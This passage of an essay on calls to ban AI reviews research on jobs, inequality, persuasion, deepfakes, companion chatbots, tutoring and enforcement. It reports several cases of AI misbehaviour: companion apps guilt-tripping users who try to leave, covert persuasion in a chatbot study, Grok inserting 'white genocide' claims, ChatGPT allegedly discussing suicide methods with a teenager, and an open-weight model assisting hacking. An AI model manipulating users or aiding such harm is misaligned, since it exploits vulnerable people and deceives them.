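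Caps make the most sense where there is a physical limit, such as a full grid or a shrinking aquifer. EirGrid's pause was in effect such a cap. A worldwide cap on AI's electricity, like the legal bounds that Stade's group wants, is harder to justify on climate grounds, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a chatbot or a cement works. A worldwide cap would suit people who want less AI for other reasons, as Heinberg did.

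## Evidence on jobs, income and economic power

Heinberg also argued that AI would worsen inequality and cited an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI would affect almost 40% of the world's jobs. The IMF gave this figure in *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024) and predicted in the same sentence that AI would replace some of these jobs and complement others.

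The estimate counts jobs that are *exposed* to AI, meaning that AI can do some of what the job requires. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the estimate, used an index that matches ten kinds of AI application, such as translation and image recognition, with 52 human abilities. It classed occupations as exposed if they scored above the median. Half of all occupations therefore had to count as exposed, however capable AI was, and the 40% is only the share of workers in that half.

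The study also considered which exposed workers AI would probably help. Judges and telemarketers are both highly exposed, but few societies would let a model sentence people on its own, so AI would probably assist judges rather than replace them. In rich countries, about 60% of jobs were exposed, and about half of those seemed more likely to gain from AI than to lose.

A job may survive even if AI speeds it up enormously. Suppose translators can do twice as much work and their fees halve. If clients then order twice as much translation, all the translators keep their jobs. If orders rise by only half, a quarter of the translators lose their jobs. No index of exposure to AI can predict which will happen, so economists have to look at what employers have done.

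### Young workers in American offices

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

They found that employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment since 2022 fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is now 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

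Employers created this gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, and did not dismiss more of them. Employment fell most in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This makes AI a more plausible cause.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI is the cause. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. By the team's calculation, the most exposed group gained 13 percentage points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and then lost 30, which leaves 17 points that the end of the boom can't explain. Controlling for higher interest rates barely changed the result. Controlling for education cut the gap between the most and least exposed groups from 18 points to 9. The smaller number is closer to AI's effect if the pandemic left graduates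 less well prepared for work. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured.

The payroll sample also overstates the change in the economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap among young workers was 13 points in the ADP records but 2 points in a large national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points.

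### Why the Danish results look different

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, identified who used AI by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development. The study linked their answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes in earnings and hours for chatbot users with changes for similar people who didn't use chatbots.

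The differences were close to zero, even for daily users, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots had changed the work itself, though. Where employers encouraged their use and provided tools and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day, and most users spent the saved time on other tasks.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the American decline. It isn't conclusive, because AI can reduce employment at firms that never adopt it. For example, an advertising agency might stop hiring junior copywriters because its clients now write their own copy with a chatbot. The Danish method would count the agency as a non-adopter and its cuts as evidence that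 something other than AI was responsible. The American method has the opposite weakness, since it would attribute to AI the effects of anything else that hit the same occupations.

The studies also cover different periods. The Danish records end in December 2024, before companies could give long programming tasks to AI agents, while the gap in the American payroll data has kept widening since then. The Danish finding of no effect is therefore only weak evidence about 2026.

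More recent studies still disagree. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used American survey data for June to August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers or risen significantly relative to older graduates. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by Stanford economists, reports that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

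These findings conflict with the payroll study less than they seem to, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a warehouse job doesn't add to the unemployment rate. In the payroll records, young people's total employment fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses. But many of them seem to have missed out on a particular kind of first job, which may matter a great deal for their later careers.

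*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is weak evidence about AI because, as the report's researchers acknowledge, comparing employment with a past trend can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of high interest rates or of companies hiring too many people in 2021.

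On balance, AI has probably started to reduce entry-level hiring in some American offices. The evidence doesn't show that it has reduced employment overall.

### Workers in the same job

AI could narrow or widen the gaps between workers in the same occupation. Most early experiments suggested it would narrow them. At a large call centre, an AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among novices and the less skilled. The best agents gained nothing, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) cites another experiment, in which professionals with degrees wrote short reports and analyses. AI cut the time they took by 40% and raised quality by 18%, and those who had done worst without it improved most.

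The call-centre assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it passed the best agents' habits on to beginners. Customers with similar problems could use similar answers, but advice that suits one business may not suit another. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser, the weaker ones ended up with lower revenues and profits than similar people without it. SIEPR attributes this to judgement, saying that the weaker entrepreneurs followed generic advice that didn't suit their business, while the stronger ones picked out advice that did.

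People may also lose the gains from AI when they stop using it. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which an AI assistant narrowed the productivity gap between people with more and less education, but the gap returned in a later exercise without AI. Heavy users of the assistant did much better in that exercise only if they had also worked hard on the original task.

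A tool that narrows gaps between workers today may not keep doing so as it improves. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, modelled workers who can either do each task themselves or delegate it to a machine, and found that inequality often falls at first and then rises as the machine improves. For example, if Ana scores 2 at drafting and 8 at dealing with clients, while Ben scores 12 and 4, Ben leads by 16 to 10. If AI drafts at level 8, Ana uses it and draws level at 16. If it improves to 12, the gap reopens with Ana ahead, because she reaches 20 while Ben, who already drafts at that level, stays at 16.

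The experiments also provide little evidence about who gets hired, because they compare people who already have jobs. Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* questions whether they imply lower inequality at all. Novices gained the most in the call-centre study, but payroll data show the largest job losses among young people. Both can be true because if each novice solves 30% more problems, 77 of them can do the work of 100, and the employer may not need the other 23.

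### Wages and profits

AI could leave wages roughly equal and still widen inequality if more of a company's income goes to its owners and less to its staff, because owners are much richer on average. According to Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%.

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025) uses an economic model to show how wage inequality and wealth inequality can move in opposite directions. Earlier automation mostly replaced people on low and middle incomes, but AI can also do the work of higher earners such as lawyers and analysts, which could reduce wage inequality. Companies save most by automating expensive work, so they adopt more AI and the return on capital rises. In the model, wealth inequality then grows because these higher earners also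 own more shares.

Some evidence suggests that output is growing faster than employment. Wilkins (2026), in *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment*, reports a calculation that productivity growth in the three American sectors that use AI most rose from 2.2% to 5.0% a year after 2022. But these sectors have only about 15% of jobs, and output per worker can rise simply because a company employs fewer people.

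Evidence on pay is contradictory. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in heavily exposed ones after 2023, and by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, with no loss of jobs. They estimated the lost pay at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The payroll study found almost the reverse, with young people losing jobs while base pay hardly changed. The Danish study didn't find a similar fall in pay either. Both studies deserve more trust on this point because they used individual pay records, while Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared whole occupations.

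Workers received about 54% of American business income in late 2025, the lowest share since official records began in 1947. That share had been falling since about 2000, so most of the decline has causes other than AI. If AI is now speeding up the decline, that would fit Heinberg's description of it as an accelerator.

### Rich and poor countries

The IMF estimates that 60% of jobs in rich countries are exposed to AI, against about 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or trade in markets. A farmer whose job isn't exposed also gains nothing from AI at work. Cazzaniga and colleagues therefore expect rich countries to see both the benefits and the damage sooner, which could widen the gap between countries even if poor countries lose no jobs.

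Some poorer countries are more vulnerable than that average suggests. In the Philippines, about 1.8 million people work in outsourcing, much of it in call centres, and most of the agents in the call-centre experiment worked in the country. AI made the beginners among them better at their jobs. But the American companies that pay them may also buy fewer hours of their time because of AI. The savings would then go to shareholders and customers abroad, where the Philippine government can't easily tax them and Philippine unions can't easily bargain for a share.

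### A few very large firms

Frontier AI favours big companies because a model is expensive to build and cheap to copy, so a firm with many customers can spread the cost. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to invest about $500 billion that year, mostly in data centres and chips. That is about Norway's annual GDP. Barr adds, as a newer reason for concentration, that AI helps its owner develop better AI, so a lead may grow by itself.

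Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. American competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results, and they call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated. These three firms alone bring the total to 2,770. But Menlo also estimated that OpenAI had half of this market in 2023, so a few firms dominate but none has a secure position. This competition is better for customers than a monopoly, but it does little for workers, because all three firms sell tools for doing the same jobs.

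Open-weight models reduce this concentration somewhat. The best one is only months behind the closed models, so a business can download abilities that were new a few months ago instead of paying a high price for them. Yet Menlo Ventures found that open models accounted for just 11% of businesses' model use in 2025, down from 19% a year earlier. Most businesses evidently preferred to pay for the newest model.

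Open weights also leave other parts of the industry as concentrated as before. Anyone who downloads a large model still needs powerful chips to run it, and will often rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The developer can stop publishing new versions at any time. A public model also can't compete with one that a laboratory keeps for its own research, and Barr's self-reinforcing lead would appear in that private use.

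Wealth on this scale also buys political influence. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support American candidates who favour light regulation of AI. This supports the abolitionists' case against partial rules.

### What a halt would change

Stopping frontier training would do little for today's young office workers, because the models that may be displacing them already exist. SIEPR reports that only about 20% of American firms used AI in the Census Bureau's survey, and the rest could adopt today's models for years after a halt. Only a ban on use, which most abolitionists want, would reverse any such effect, but it would also take AI assistants away from novice call-centre workers.

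The case for stopping is stronger for AI that doesn't exist yet. Past technologies left people plenty to do because machines could do only some kinds of work. A superintelligence could do nearly all work, and then neither higher demand nor retraining would protect wages. The labour-market studies can't test this because they measure the effects of weaker models. Someone who expects such AI soon can reasonably support a permanent ban on it even if every study so far has found no effect on employment.

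Other remedies are better suited to the losses that have probably begun. Collective bargaining can protect people who have jobs, as it did Hollywood's screenwriters, but people who haven't been hired have no contract to negotiate. Strict protection for existing staff could also make employers more reluctant to take on beginners. A subsidy for first jobs would help beginners more directly. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services, according to Irwin and Brown. He prefers this to cash payments because workers who can choose between employers get better pay and conditions.

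If profits grow at the expense of wages, the obvious response is taxation. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and nothing comparable on software, which gives them a small incentive to choose software over workers. Governments could change that without restricting AI, and many critics who see ownership as the problem would start there. But a country can tax only the profits within its jurisdiction, which makes it hard to tax companies that earn profits internationally.

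Competition law could stop the largest firms from buying their rivals or favouring their own models on their cloud platforms. This would lower prices, but Barr warns that competition alone would not reduce inequality. A moratorium might help or hurt competition, depending on its design. If every developer had to stop at the same level of ability, smaller firms could catch up with the leaders. If governments instead licensed a few trusted laboratories to continue, they would protect the companies whose power the critics fear.

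## Evidence on public information, relationships and learning

Weinberg fears that AI will harm people's sense of truth, and the Vatican fears that it will harm their relationships. Many teachers worry that students who have a chatbot do their work will not learn to think. Researchers have now run large experiments on persuasion, companionship and teaching that bear on these concerns.

### Persuasion in experiments

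In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

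The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to supply information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But the most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The team estimated that a model optimised in every way they tested would shift people's views by 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. The errors didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

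In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI competed against people offered cash prizes, including four world debating champions. It beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, and coaching them on its methods did not close the gap. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time at human speed, instead of nearly 300 almost instantly. So AI wins because it can produce relevant claims faster than anyone can type. This advantage comes from the technology itself, so a change of owner would not remove it.

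A halt to frontier training wouldn't remove it either, because the models needed for it already exist. In the 2025 study, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o once a second model chose the best of a dozen possible replies at each turn.

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, enough to move someone of median scepticism to about the 67th percentile.

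### Persuasion in everyday use

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), talking to an AI advocate changed people's preferences between candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections more than video advertisements typically do. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and few people choose to debate a chatbot that disagrees with them.

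Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it, first for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

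Eight weeks of using the stealthy chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the smaller shift can't be distinguished from zero. The stealthy chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject were no more persuaded. Users also rated the stealthy chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

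This is the best evidence so far about persuasion in ordinary use, and it is fairly reassuring. But it covers only one issue, and even a one-point shift could decide a close election. A company could also train a model to persuade rather than just instructing it to.

Hidden persuasion also depends on who writes a chatbot's instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could catch such changes by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

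### AI fakes in elections

AI fakes appear to have disrupted the 2024 elections less than many people expected. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 known uses of AI in those elections and found that half involved no attempt to deceive, as when a candidate used AI to translate a speech. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year, though they could have missed the most convincing fakes.

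In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote.

American campaigns used far more AI in their advertising in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. In September, Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 political advertisements made or enhanced with AI, 69% of which didn't disclose its use. By October the project had found 220, worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). The $137 million is about 1% of the nearly $11 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact had forecast for all political advertising in the cycle.

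*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) calls James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election. PolitiFact describes an advertisement in which a lifelike fake of him says that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Talarico won, but his victory is weak evidence that fakes don't work, because Republicans lost up and down the ballot and he might have won by more without the advertisements. To measure their effect, researchers would have to show them to some voters and not to others.

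AI fakes could also do harm by making people doubt what is real. In experiments by Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno with more than 15,000 Americans, politicians who dismissed a genuine scandal as misinformation won back some support if people had read about it, but not if they had seen a video. Video may become less convincing as people learn how easy it is to fake. Chatbots are little help in checking. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports tests in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves.

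Americans' trust in the news media was falling well before generative AI. In Gallup's polls, the share with at least a fair amount of trust fell from 54% in 2003 to 34% in 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. It had fallen to 28% by 2025, and AI might be making the decline worse.

Chatbots can also inform voters. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that they correctly answered about 92–95% of questions about when, where and how to vote, though they did worse in Spanish. Only 8% of American adults, or about 21 million people, said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. If each had asked one question about voting procedures, between 1 and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer. It is unclear whether they would have got fewer wrong answers by asking a neighbour.

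### How much synthetic content people consume

It now costs almost nothing to make a song or an article, so the amount of AI content produced is a poor guide to how much people read or hear. The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of all new music uploaded, according to its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Yet such tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (April 2026). In 2025, 85% of those streams were fraudulent, usually because someone had used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine plays of AI music make up less than half a percent of all streams. Deezer gave similar figures in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026).

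Deezer found that nearly half of the people who switch to it from another service arrive with AI tracks in their playlists, Music Business Worldwide reports, though someone with a single AI track would be counted. Deezer licenses its detection software, which gives it a reason to publicise the problem. It also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so its listeners probably hear less AI music than other services' customers.

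Written articles show a similar gap. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI wrote about half of new English-language web articles but only 14% of those that ranked well in Google searches. These figures are rough because they rely on AI detectors, which make mistakes.

The damage from "slop" therefore depends heavily on what platforms recommend. A company that earns money from clicks has less reason to filter it out than one whose customers pay for music they like. But filtering only moves the work to editors and moderators. In October OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories in real news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. Small newsrooms would once have assumed that a well-written article from a stranger had taken someone a day to write.

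### Companion chatbots and loneliness

A *companion chatbot* plays the part of a friend or partner and remembers what the user tells it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) was a 21-day trial with 183 participants that compared chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, with playing word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

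The trial is good evidence against a large and rapid effect on the average person. It could have missed a modest effect, because a comparison of two groups of about 90 people often fails to detect differences smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Three weeks may also be too short for people to lose touch with friends.

Studies of longer or heavier use are more worrying, but they make it hard to tell cause from effect. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and socialised less, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because users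 spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can rule out a third cause, such as a divorce that makes someone both unhappier and more attached to a chatbot.

Companies make some AI companions hard to leave. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six companion apps said goodbye. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot replied with guilt, neediness or a hint of something the user would miss. In experiments, such tactics made people send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. These tactics are not inherent to language models, and a regulator could forbid them without banning companions.

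A different design may do some good. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After eight weeks the symptoms of users with depression had fallen by about half on average, considerably more than in a group waiting for access. Clinicians monitored the conversations and could step in. Comparison with a waiting list makes any treatment look more effective, since attention alone helps people, but the result still somewhat supports McCarthy's defence of machine psychotherapy.

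The average time Americans spent with friends fell from about 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 34 minutes in 2019, before companion chatbots became popular. Television and social media may have contributed, but their users still watched or wrote to other people. A companion chatbot takes the other person's place, so AI may be contributing to the decline in a new way.

### Harm to vulnerable users

Averages provide little information about the few people whom a chatbot harms badly. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, saying he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and over several months came to confide in it about wanting to die. According to their complaint, the chatbot sometimes urged him to seek help but also discussed methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note.

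OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had already acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which people in distress are likely to have. It introduced parental controls the following month.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with one of the company's chatbot characters. In late 2025 the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle her case and several others.

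Individual cases can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them were presumably already in distress, and some may have got help because of the chatbot. But if safeguards failed for 1% of them, that would affect about 12,000 people a week.

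The plaintiffs in the Raine lawsuit blame OpenAI's design choices, such as giving ChatGPT a memory and a warm, agreeable manner that encouraged dependence. A claim of defective design usually argues that the company could have made the product safer, so the lawsuit supports building better chatbots or keeping them away from children. An abolitionist could reply that a general-purpose model is hard to make safe because the memory and warmth that endanger some users also make it useful to others. A developer can limit long conversations, alert parents or pass a user to a trained person, but each of these measures also restricts people who are in no danger.

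### Trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials of AI tutors in schools have had very different results.

| Trial | How students used the tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons that a teacher planned and led | Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Tennessee | As optional help during compulsory practice | Test scores rose by 0.06–0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as without AI |
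| Turkey | For practice, with an ordinary chatbot that gave answers on request | Scores in an exam without AI were 17% lower |

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial that Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI ran with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini mostly asked questions, and only about 2% of its messages gave direct solutions.

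The gain would take an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. *Teaching with Gemini* equates this to more than a year of extra progress, partly because students in poorer countries typically learn little in a year. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. Some of the gain may have come from the tablets or from working in pairs, since the trial introduced neither in the other classrooms.

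Stronger students benefited most. A student who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, while one who started equally far below gained about 0.06. If that pattern holds elsewhere, AI tutors will widen gaps between students even where they help nearly everyone.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling maths students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. The treatment group practised on the website Khan Academy and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Hardly any did so regularly, and the median student wrote to it in just 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The students' gains were close to what Khan Academy produces without AI, so the practice itself probably explains them. "The issue is that most students don't use it [as a good tutor],"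 Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat. LA School Report describes another study in which students used an AI tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although their schools expected an hour.

The Turkish trial, which is older, suggests how a tutor can do harm. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested different versions of GPT-4 for maths practice with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the control group but scored 17% worse in an exam taken without it. Many of them had asked the chatbot for the answer. A version that gave hints rather than answers raised practice scores even more and did not lower exam scores.

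Unrestricted AI help doesn't always harm learning. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) report better learning among 334 university students who were preparing for an exam and would be paid for good results. Those students had a reason to understand the material, whereas a student doing homework the night before it is due mainly wants to finish.

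Similar models helped some students and apparently set others back, so the results seem to depend heavily on the setting and the design of the tutor. But students most often use a general-purpose chatbot without a teacher watching, which is closest to the version that did harm in Turkey. Even if a school chooses a better tutor, it can't easily stop students from using a worse one at home.

The average maths score in the OECD's international tests dropped by almost 15 points between 2018 and 2022, roughly three-quarters of a year of learning. Students sat the 2022 tests before ChatGPT existed, so it could not have caused the drop. The pandemic probably accounts for much of it.

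### Skills that fade

Adults can also lose skills or fail to learn them. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterward, against 67% for those without one. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than people who had it write the code. The sample is small, but the mechanism is the same as in Turkey.

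Narrow AI can have this effect as well. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so the two groups of patients may have differed. If the loss of skill is real, it supports Heinberg's warning about dependence, but it involves a medical tool that few people would want to ban.

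Patients could still be better off overall, because randomised trials have found that doctors detect more growths with such AI than without it. But they would be worse off whenever the system failed, or in a hospital that couldn't afford it. Airlines faced the same problem with autopilots, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Hospitals could likewise schedule some examinations without AI.

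## Whether a total ban could be defined and enforced

To ban AI, lawmakers would have to define what is prohibited, and authorities would have to be able to catch violators. Both tasks get harder as the ban gets broader.

### Defining AI

The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, this definition includes the formula a bank uses to predict whether a borrower will repay. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that narrowed the definition by excluding some uses of well-established methods such as logistic regression. An unclear definition would matter more in a law that abolished AI, because it would affect who counted as a criminal and not just which firms had extra paperwork.

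The line between AI and ordinary statistics is blurred, as logistic regression shows. This method, which medical statisticians have used for decades, multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A single artificial neuron of the classic kind does the same calculation, and a neural network is many neurons connected together. A law against neural networks must therefore either forbid a standard tool of medical research or set a limit on the number of neurons.

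A broad definition of AI would cover a lot of software that nobody worries about, such as satellite navigation, which finds routes with descendants of an algorithm that AI researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. A narrow definition would miss much of what abolitionists object to. If a law banned only software that learns from data, a welfare office could hire a statistician to work out once how much each factor should count, print the results as a table of points and have clerks add up each claimant's score, which would leave claimants no better off than the software did.

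Courts regularly handle vague laws, such as those against cruelty or fraud, and an abolitionist might argue that they could handle a ban on all AI too. But nearly everyone agrees on the central cases of cruelty and fraud, whereas many people who broke an AI ban would be running software they had never thought of as AI.

A limit on training compute avoids most of this trouble. For a language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors can also estimate this number without looking at the model, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time.

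A compute limit covers only large models. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to train, less than 1/300,000 of the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. One H100 chip can do that in an afternoon. To stop someone from training a face-recognition system of similar size, a government would have to police individual chips. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using about 800,000 examples generated mainly with its R1 model.

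### Copies already downloaded

Meta announced in March 2025 that people had downloaded its open-weight Llama models a billion times. By Raschka's count in December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 open-weight models lagged by an average of four months.

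Open-weight models are a little further behind the frontier in hacking ability, but that gap has been shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for two recent models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of the two, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking and risky biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

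The Decoder reports that the institute calls open weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but also lists their advantages. Users can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can change or shut down. These advantages might lead a hospital to choose an open-weight model, but they would also make the model hard for an abolitionist government to remove.

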